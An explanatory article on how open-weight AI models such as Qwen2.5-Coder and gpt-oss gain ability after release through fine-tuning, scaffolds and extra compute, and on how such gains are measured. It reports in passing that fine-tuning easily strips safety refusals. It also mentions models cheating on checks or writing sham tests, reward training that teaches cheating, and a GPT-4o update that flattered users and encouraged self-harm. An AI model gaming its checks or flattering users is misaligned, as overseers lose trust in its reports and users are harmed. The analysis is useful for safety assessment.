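# How open-weight AI models become more capable after release

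## Open weights and why a model's abilities are not fixed at release

In November 2024 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model with about 32 billion parameters. It solved 6.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test made from real software issues. By February 2026 a group in Beijing had turned the same model into a system that solved 70.8% of them, as Song, Huang and colleagues reported in *SWE-Master* (2026).

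Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters. People outside Alibaba, its developer, produced the later gain in its abilities. Safety judgements about AI models usually rest on tests that the developer runs before publication, but other people will go on changing an open-weight model after those tests.

### What a developer publishes

Nearly all current general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and they largely determine the model's output for a given input. ("Parameters" also covers a few other learned numbers, but people use the two terms interchangeably.) Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes.

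The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review published by the British government, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting pre-trained model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then refines it with far less computation. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, and the training procedure rewards those that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a unit test on a piece of code. Fine-tuning is the general name for further training of existing weights with much less computation than the original run, and people other than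 the original developer can do it.

Qwen published its coding model as a Base model, which it describes as a foundation for developers to fine-tune, and an Instruct model, which it describes as the official version and which can chat directly. The official release version is the instruction-following version that the developer itself publishes and tests, and headline scores and safety results normally refer to it. Qwen uses "base model" for a model that has had only pre-training, while Song and colleagues use it for the model they started from, which was the Instruct version. The second usage suits a discussion of later gains better, so here a base model is any published model that a later modification starts from.

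A model's published weights are a file of manageable size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the size of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company released in August 2025, as 60.8 gibibytes. The whole model fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU). Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, was running Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on his Mac by 12 November 2024.

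A closed model stays on the developer's computers. Customers send requests and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API), and the developer can filter both, keep records and close accounts. Some developers, including OpenAI, also sell fine-tuning through the API, but they supervise it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can change any weight, remove any filters that came with it, run the modified model in private and share copies. That freedom is also why developers release weights. Bengio and colleagues list adaptations for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, and people who run a model on their own devices need not send sensitive data to anyone.

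The developers of most open-weight models withhold the training data and much of the code, so these models are not open source in the usual sense. People who download a model therefore cannot rebuild it from scratch, but they need only the weights to modify it. Licences restrain some users, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as hard to enforce and cites the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's open-weight models in breach of their licence.

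### Three routes to later gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), an early survey, sorted later improvements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. For a model with published weights, it is simpler to sort improvements by what someone does to make them. They can change the weights, build software around the model, or use more computation each time it runs.

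Changing the weights usually means fine-tuning, which can take little computing power. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) describes fine-tuning the Qwen coding model on just over 8,000 records of worked tasks, in 12 hours on eight GPUs. That is 96 GPU-hours, against 2.1 million for OpenAI's training of gpt-oss-120b on chips of the same generation. The comparison is rough, because the two models differ and the 96 hours exclude the work of producing the records. The fine-tuned model solved 38.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.2% for the unmodified model in the same surrounding software. Davidson and colleagues put the typical computing cost of fine-tuning below 1% of the original training cost, and sometimes below 0.01%, without counting human labour.

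The training data can come from other, usually stronger, models, a method called distillation. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen's model on task records from MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. Neither of those models existed when Qwen published its own in November 2024, so no test at that time could have included distillation from them.

A model's scaffold is the software around it. On its own, a language model turns text into more text. A scaffold passes some of that text as commands to tools such as a terminal, a file editor or a web browser, returns the results to the model, keeps notes, and repeats the loop until the task ends or the budget runs out. The weights do not change. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI systems, calls the scaffold the only route to improvement for a closed model behind an API. That is slightly too strong, because some developers sell fine-tuning services.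 The paper also notes that a scaffold's configuration can be a short document that people review, copy and publish, whereas a fine-tuned model is a large opaque file. However, an ability that depends on the scaffold disappears whenever someone runs the model without it.

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, for example to reason at greater length before answering or to attempt a problem several times. The gpt-oss models have three reasoning levels, which the user sets with a keyword. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the low level and 92.5% at the high level, with the same weights and no tools.

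People combine these methods. In the Qwen case, supervised fine-tuning brought the score to 57.8% within a suitable scaffold, reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%, and choosing among eight attempts at each task raised it to 70.8%. Getting a model to show the most it can do, by any such method, is called elicitation.

A model's effective capability is what it can do together with the best fine-tuning, scaffold and inference-time compute available at a given date. In symbols, let *w* be the published weights, *M(t)* the set of methods available at date *t*, and *S* the score on some fixed set of tasks. Then

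$$E(w,t)=\max_{m \in M(t)} S(m(w)).$$

The weights in this definition never change, but the set of available methods, *M(t)*, does. Published methods rarely disappear, so *M(t)* grows, and effective capability, *E*, can rise or stay level but should not fall. A test on release day uses only a few of the methods available then, so it gives at best a lower bound on effective capability at that date. The size and speed of later gains have to be measured, because the definition does not fix them. Which methods count as "available" also depends on whose budget and skill one has in mind.

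### What a benchmark score measures

People measure effective capability indirectly, through benchmark scores, which come from running a model on a fixed set of tasks under fixed rules. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives the project's code and a description of a fault or missing feature, and has to produce a patch (a set of edits to the code). A grading program applies the patch, then runs tests that failed on the original code but should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. A score of 6.2% therefore means the model solved 31 of the 500 tasks, and 70.8% means it solved 354.

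A score depends on the set-up as well as the model. OpenAI reports 47.9%, 52.6% and 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified at its low, medium and high reasoning levels. The Qwen scores also come from different set-ups, with the 6.2% measured in a scaffold called OpenHands and the 61.4% in a lighter adaptation of it. In the 70.8% run, a second model picked one of the eight attempts after reading test cases along with the patch, and a programmer facing a new bug may not have such test cases.

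A benchmark score can be lower than the weights could support because of a poor scaffold, a tight limit on steps or a refusal to answer. It can also be too high, because the test questions may have been in the training data or the task may contain a shortcut. Song and colleagues, for example, blocked two commands that display a project's history because the history can reveal the correct fix. Even an accurate score tends to overstate practical usefulness, because benchmark tasks leave out much of the complexity of real work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Points on different benchmarks are also not equivalent, so a five-point rise on one may reflect a larger improvement than a five-point rise on another.

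### Refusals and ability

Developers train the official versions of their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. Removing those refusals changes which requests a model will answer but does not by itself make the model more capable, although discussions of "uncensored" models often treat the two as the same.

OpenAI's researchers treated removing refusals and raising ability as separate steps when they examined gpt-oss before its release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, held up. To raise the model's ability in biology and cybersecurity, the researchers also needed specialised data and training with tools.

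Fine-tuning can raise a model's test score by ending its refusals as well as by making it more capable. On one set of written questions about biological risk, the version of gpt-oss with its safety training intact scored zero because it refused to answer. Comparing that zero with a modified version's score would overstate how much knowledge fine-tuning added, since some of it was already in the weights. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement on their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. Measuring the gain in ability requires comparing the modified model with a version of the original that no longer refuses.

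Removing a model's safeguards is also easier than raising its ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo even the fine-tuning methods that developers designed to resist tampering. Özcan and colleagues point out that well-meaning users can also remove safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose. Raising ability takes suitable data, an environment to practise in and more computation, and it may not work. A safety judgement about an open-weight model should probably assume that the model will lose its refusals,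 which leaves its ability as the uncertain part.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Closed models gain ability after release in the same ways, as customers build scaffolds around them and developers allow longer reasoning and continue the post-training. But a closed model's developer keeps control of it and can test it again when a better scaffold appears, tighten the filters, limit access to some customers or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned from outside evaluations that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and went back to an earlier version. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic disabled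 both models for every customer in the world because it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI acknowledged that it would be unable to add safeguards later or revoke access. Casper and colleagues recorded over 3 million downloads of the model a month. A hosting site can take a model's files down, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks that this slows the spread and that a safer replacement can make a model obsolete sooner. But existing copies keep working, and users can ignore an update. A developer would also lose the ability to recall closed weights if they were stolen, because the thief could keep using a copy just as a downloader can. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

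Because the release of open weights can't be undone, one worry is that a model may be safe now and dangerous later. A developer could test a model, find it below every danger threshold and publish it, and methods that appear a year later could raise the same model's abilities above a threshold. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one thought to be hazardous.

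The opposite view is that later gains are small when the developer has already done extensive post-training. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues expected fine-tuning gpt-oss to bring targeted improvements but no dramatic general shift. Newer models may also overtake improved older ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, all open models, scored between 73% and 74% on SWE-bench Verified without outside modification, higher than the rebuilt Qwen system.

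Both views can hold for the same model. When other models overtake it, its release adds less to the existing danger (its marginal risk), but the total danger (the absolute risk) is unchanged. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines Lab defended the release of its Inkling models mainly on the ground that it added little marginal risk, after a fine-tuning study meant to draw out the models' worst-case abilities. The company called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and said it had also considered whether Inkling's accessibility and capacity for customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use.

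## How later gains are measured

A ten-point gain on one benchmark is not equivalent to a ten-point gain on another, because tests differ in how they score answers and how hard their questions are. Guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options but roughly zero on a programming test. A slightly better model can score much higher if most of the questions are of medium difficulty, while a much better model may barely improve its score if the remaining questions are all very hard. Some tests report perplexity instead of a percentage. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Published scores often don't show whether a new scaffold helped a model more than a round of fine-tuning, because the inventors of the two methods used different benchmarks.

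In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed training compute as a common unit for measuring later enhancements. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher across a wide range of tasks, so an enhancement can be measured by how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, which is called its compute-equivalent gain.

### Calculating the compute-equivalent gain

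The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a family of models that differ mainly in the computation spent on training them. Test each one without the enhancement, and fit a curve *f* that relates training compute to score.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with compute *C*, and measure its new score, *p\**.
3. Find the point on the curve where an unenhanced model would reach *p\**, and read off its training compute, *C′*.
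4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

In symbols,

$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}=\frac{f^{-1}(p^*)}{C}.$$

Suppose a family of models scores 30% on a benchmark after 1 unit of training compute, 40% after 10 units and 50% after 100. Fine-tuning raises the 1-unit model's score from 30% to 40%. Without fine-tuning, a model would need 10 units to score 40%, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. On a second benchmark, the same family scores 30%, 50% and 70%, and fine-tuning again adds ten points to the 1-unit model's score. A model without fine-tuning would reach 40% on this benchmark with about 3.2 units, so the compute-equivalent gain is only about 3.2. When the score rises by *s* points for every tenfold increase in compute, an improvement of *d* points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 to the power *d*/*s*.

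Davidson and colleagues took scores from other researchers' papers instead of running their own experiments. Those papers seldom tested enough models to fit a curve, so for most techniques the team looked for a smaller model with the enhancement that beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation, though the comparison cannot show how much more.

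### The 2023 estimates

The survey was the first to systematically estimate the gains from many techniques. Most of the techniques had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and many were above 20. The table gives examples from each of the five classes of technique.

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
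|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | From none (translation) to over 20 (mathematics, facts) | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Putting solved examples in the prompt | From about 2 to over 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions and learns from failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
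| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | From about 5 to over 67 | About 10% | Unchanged |

Each technique in the survey required one-time computation of at most roughly a tenth of that used in the original training. However, several that needed little or no one-time computation were expensive to run. That expense matters a great deal to a company that serves millions of requests, but much less to a person who wants one difficult answer and can pay 200 times the usual price for it.

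These figures do not carry over directly to a model published today. The survey mostly covered models from the GPT-3 period, and developers have since built several of its techniques into their official releases. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, had one of the largest estimated gains in the survey (over 3,900 on a test of instruction-following, but none on many other tests). This training is now standard, so someone who modifies a current release starts from a model that already has that improvement.

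Later measurements have been narrower. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the method to reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through problems at length. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and estimated that o1, the first reasoning model, had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA. Across three mathematics and science tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. A comparison of two Claude models suggested that roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think longer during use.

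Epoch AI described its estimates as highly uncertain. It had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and it ignored other improvements developers made in the same period. It also had too few data points to fit a curve for Qwen or DeepSeek, two of the main open-weight families, so the best later estimate of this kind is based on closed models.

### How far to trust the measure

A compute-equivalent gain is specific to one technique and one task. Toolformer's gain ranged from 1, meaning no improvement, to more than 20, depending on the task. A model with a gain of 10 in mathematics does as well in mathematics as one trained with ten times the compute, but the extra training would also have improved many other abilities.

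The shape of the curve can affect the estimated gain more than the enhancement itself does. If extra training compute barely raises the score on a benchmark, then *s* in the formula above is small, and even a modest improvement produces an enormous estimated gain. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific text. They estimated that the fine-tuning, combined with a method that takes the most common of many answers, had a gain of 6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1,200,000 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They judged some of these figures "implausibly high" and attributed them to the simple curve they had fitted.

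Compute-equivalent gain may be impossible to calculate for scaffolds. A bare language model cannot run commands or edit files however long its developer trains it, so there is no value for *C′*. Qwen2.5-Coder's rise from 6.2% to 70.8% on SWE-bench Verified has no compute-equivalent gain either, because the published scores come from several set-ups and there is no matching curve for unenhanced models. Comparing one scaffold with another would avoid the problem, but in 2023 there was little data for such comparisons. Most results in software engineering and cybersecurity are still reported as raw scores.

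The estimated gain also depends on which models are used for the curve. Using PaLM, Davidson and colleagues first estimated a gain of about 9 or more on several tests for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. But Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. With a different family of models, the estimates fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger unenhanced model did worse than the smaller one, so the formula produced a meaningless 0.05. The second set of benchmarks also included less mathematics, so the choice of models explains only part of the fall in the estimates.

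Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the measure experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was about 8 times at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder one, so a single number could not describe it. They also tested several improvements separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but they measured 7.9 times.

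Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to pre-training in very small models, so the exact shortfall may not apply to fine-tuning and scaffolds. Still, Davidson and colleagues had suspected a similar shortfall for post-training enhancements. Multiplying the rows of the table above would be unwise, because two enhancements may well fix the same mistakes.

The 2023 figures are biased in both directions. Many are lower bounds, so they understate the gains. But researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their method does well, and when a benchmark offered several comparisons, the survey usually kept the one with the highest gain. It seems reasonable to conclude that cheap enhancements often improved performance as much as a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute would have on the tasks they suited. The individual figures deserve little weight, and forecasts of future gains,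 which developers need when they set a safety margin, are uncertain for the same reasons.

### Errors in before-and-after comparisons

Any measure of improvement, in points or in compute, depends on a baseline score and a later score, and researchers usually take more care over the later one. A badly run baseline can make the improvement look larger than it is. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) examined a series of papers reporting that blending supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other. Two bugs in widely used training software had weakened the supervised fine-tuning in the comparison. The worse bug made the software learn from only the first small batch of examples in each training step. Fixing both bugs raised the fine-tuned model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0.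 The older two-stage method then averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best of the newer methods.

The original model can also score too low because of how researchers test it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower starting scores than the official or standardised figures for the same models. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model had when tested properly. They suspected unsuitable prompt formats, sampling settings and limits on answer length, all of which a user can correct without changing any weights. However, they compared published figures and did not retest the trained models, which might also have scored higher under better conditions. Their critique therefore does not show how large the true gains were, or that there were none.

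Allowing a model more turns or computation can raise its score even if the model itself has not improved. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of reinforcement-learning experiments, describes a model that kept failing questions that required several searches. When the experimenters raised the limit to four turns, accuracy rose by about 15 points, and the account attributes the whole rise to the new limit rather than to learning. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a scaffold that made the model stop and report difficulties raised its scores on puzzle games, but it also used more computation in every comparison, which may explain some of the gain.

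Test questions can leak into the training data, and a model may then recall answers that it appears to work out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a widely used subset of MATH. The Qwen model completed the question word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On a test published after the Qwen model, its rate was zero. Leakage helps explain why, in earlier research, Qwen models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards still produced a reliable improvement but random rewards did not. Leakage therefore does not account for all the gains from reinforcement learning.

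SWE-bench Verified has the same problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Leakage may not inflate a fine-tuned model's gain, since the starting model may have seen the same tasks. But fine-tuning might make memorised fixes easier to retrieve, and a newer teacher model could pass on answers that the starting model never saw.

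Another error comes from testing many models and reporting the best. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices a model makes as it answers. Scores on small tests typically varied by 5 to 15 points. The 2024 AIME test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

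Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 people fine-tune a model whose true score is 30%, and none of them improves it. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the 20 will on average score about 39%. Reporting only that model would show an apparent nine-point gain that will vanish on a second run. Picking the top model from a large public collection such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, can exaggerate gains in the same way. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the model on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, averaged over many runs.

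Reported gains can shrink when models are retested carefully. The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15% from reinforcement learning. Over ten runs on the 2024 AIME, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured scores of 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% for the three models, compared with 28.7% for the model all three were trained from. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same model, scored 37.0% and also improved on other tests.

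Finally, a real and repeatable improvement may be confined to one benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised a model called LIMR from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 AIME, but it scored 7.8% on the 2025 edition, slightly below its starting model's 8.7%. Gains from supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning carried over better. OpenThinker, a model trained this way, gained about 18 points on the 2024 test and 19 on the 2025 one.

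Gains on one kind of task can come with losses on another. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) compares two versions of a model trained with different reinforcement learning. One scored 26.9 points higher on a test of tool use in conversations about telecoms services, but 10.6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. That version's training had alternated single tool calls with single replies. This suited conversation but may have hindered long software tasks, where making several calls at once works better.

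## How fine-tuning raises a released model's ability

Fine-tuning starts from the published weights and adjusts them in many small steps. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the result, and makes those changes. Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in where the examples come from and how the program judges the result.

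### Training on worked examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs a collection of good answers. In software engineering these are usually task records, which log everything a model did as it read the code, ran commands and wrote a patch. Developers have a model attempt thousands of tasks, keep the records of attempts that passed the tests, and throw the rest away. The training program then goes through each record token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. It minimises

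$$L(w)=-\sum_t \log p_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where *x* is the task, *y_t* is the token at position *t*, and *p_w* is the probability that the model with weights *w* gives to that token after seeing the earlier ones. The output is a set of weights of the same size as before, and the new model tends to work through a task the way the records did.

A fine-tuned model also copies bad habits in the records it is trained on, so it matters how those records are filtered. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to write tests for real changes to software. They kept only successful records and removed those in which the model had cheated, for example by searching the source code for the expected text without running it. The fine-tuned model wrote working tests for 78.4% of 320 changes, compared with 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model at the time.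 A further 4.1% of the fine-tuned model's results and 7.2% of Claude's were sham tests.

Distillation uses the same training, but a stronger model, the teacher, writes the records. The model being trained, the student, can therefore learn methods it would rarely or never have produced itself. DeepSeek, for example, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long passages of reasoning from its much larger R1 model. A student too weak to follow the teacher's reasoning may copy its style without getting more answers right, and it can also copy the teacher's mistakes.

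Continued pre-training trains the model on more plain text, such as scientific papers or source code, with the same next-token objective as the original pre-training. It can teach the model new facts and vocabulary, but it usually takes far more text and computation than the other methods. The model can also lose older skills, including instruction following, as its weights change, so developers often mix in general text and repeat the instruction training afterwards.

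Developers sometimes use continued pre-training to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model had stopped improving under reinforcement learning. It improved again after continued pre-training on text that often showed habits such as checking one's work and backtracking.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

This method needs problems and an automatic check, but no worked answers. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16. The check gives each attempt a reward *R*, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

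$$A=\frac{R-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. The changed model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

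The model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all fail or all pass, because no attempt scores better than another. Training reinforces whatever passes the check, so a weak check can teach the model to cheat. The model can also settle early on a few ways of answering, which researchers call entropy collapse. Its attempts then become too similar to teach it much.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes an attempt to keep the method working for much longer than usual. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. To slow the collapse, they penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and replaced the copy with a newer version whenever progress stalled. Training needed a good deal of human attention. At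 one stage the model began repeating its answers without stopping, and the researchers had to add a penalty for that.

### Adapters and merging

Updating every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the training program stores extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It leaves the original matrix of weights *W* in each chosen layer unchanged and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

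$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is a small number, such as 16, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A layer in a 32-billion-parameter model might have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 26,214,400 of its weights, while LoRA with a rank of 16 trains 2 × 5,120 × 16 = 163,840 numbers, or about 0.6% as many.

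*B* starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can add the correction to *W* permanently or share it as a small separate file. LoRA works with any of the training methods above, but two thin matrices can express only some of the changes that a full update could. That is often enough for a narrow skill but may be too little for a large body of new material.

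Merging combines models that people have already fine-tuned, without further training. If *w*₀ is the shared starting model and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are its fine-tuned versions, a simple merge is

$$w=w_0+\sum_i \lambda_i\,(w_i-w_0),$$

where each λ sets how much of one version's change to include. The arithmetic is cheap enough for an ordinary computer. It generally works only for models with the same design and a common ancestor, because otherwise the same position in two files can play unrelated roles. The changes can also cancel out. If one version raised a weight by 0.04 and another lowered it by 0.03, adding both leaves a change of 0.01, which may serve neither purpose. Users therefore tend to try many mixtures and keep the best.

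### What fine-tuning costs

Ai2, an American research institute, has published unusually full cost figures. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. About nine of those days went on post-training, partly because Ai2 had to run each stage several times to find good settings. After the release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1. *SERA* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter coding agent that Ai2 built for $2,000, including the cost of generating the training data.

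| Project | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of Olmo 3 Think 32B, including post-training | About 1,380,000 | $2.75 million |
| Further reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 | About 113,000 | About $226,000 at $2 an hour |
| NVIDIA's long reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model | About 16,000 | About $32,000 at $2 an hour |
| SERA, data generation and supervised fine-tuning | 960 | $2,000 |

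The projects used different models, so the table gives only a rough comparison. SERA cost less than a thousandth as much as Olmo 3's entire training. *SERA* also reports matching SkyRL, an earlier reinforcement learning project, at 1/26 of the cost.

Making the data can take more compute than the training itself. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Ai2 spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours generating and filtering synthetic data for Olmo 3's post-training. That is more than three times the hours listed in the table for the original training, though the two used different types of chip, so the hours are not equivalent. But the data only has to be made once. Ai2 published 200,000 task records along with SERA, and anyone can now fine-tune another model on them, paying only for the training.

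### Whether fine-tuning adds ability or uncovers it

A fine-tuned model scores higher than its starting model, but the ability behind the new score may already have been in the starting model's weights. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training mainly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour learned in pre-training. Its best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can raise a model's mathematics score more than supervised fine-tuning on millions of examples. The article accepts that fine-tuning can also teach new skills, but considers this much less efficient and notes that it is hard to show that a skill is entirely new.

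Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* when a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning created new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the original model however many attempts both get.

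Yue and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

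A model can guess a right answer if it tries often enough, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems. For 24 of the 25 problems the starting model had solved, at least one of its solutions was sound. Guessing is also unlikely to pass a full set of programming tests, and results on those tests showed the same pattern. By contrast, the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored well above its starting model at every number of attempts.

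Later experiments mostly support the basic finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved afterward. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from putting answers in the expected format, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

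Making a rare success reliable can still matter a great deal in practice. If a task requires 20 independent steps to all go right, and each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 67% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues formally that training which only improves a model's existing basic skills can make a task that combines them achievable for the first time. The same training may weaken less common skills.

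### Longer and better-designed training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. NVIDIA's ProRL project provided an early test with a long training run. Single-attempt scores rose by an average of 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. ProRL's developers argued that the model had gained abilities its starting model lacked, particularly on some of the puzzles.

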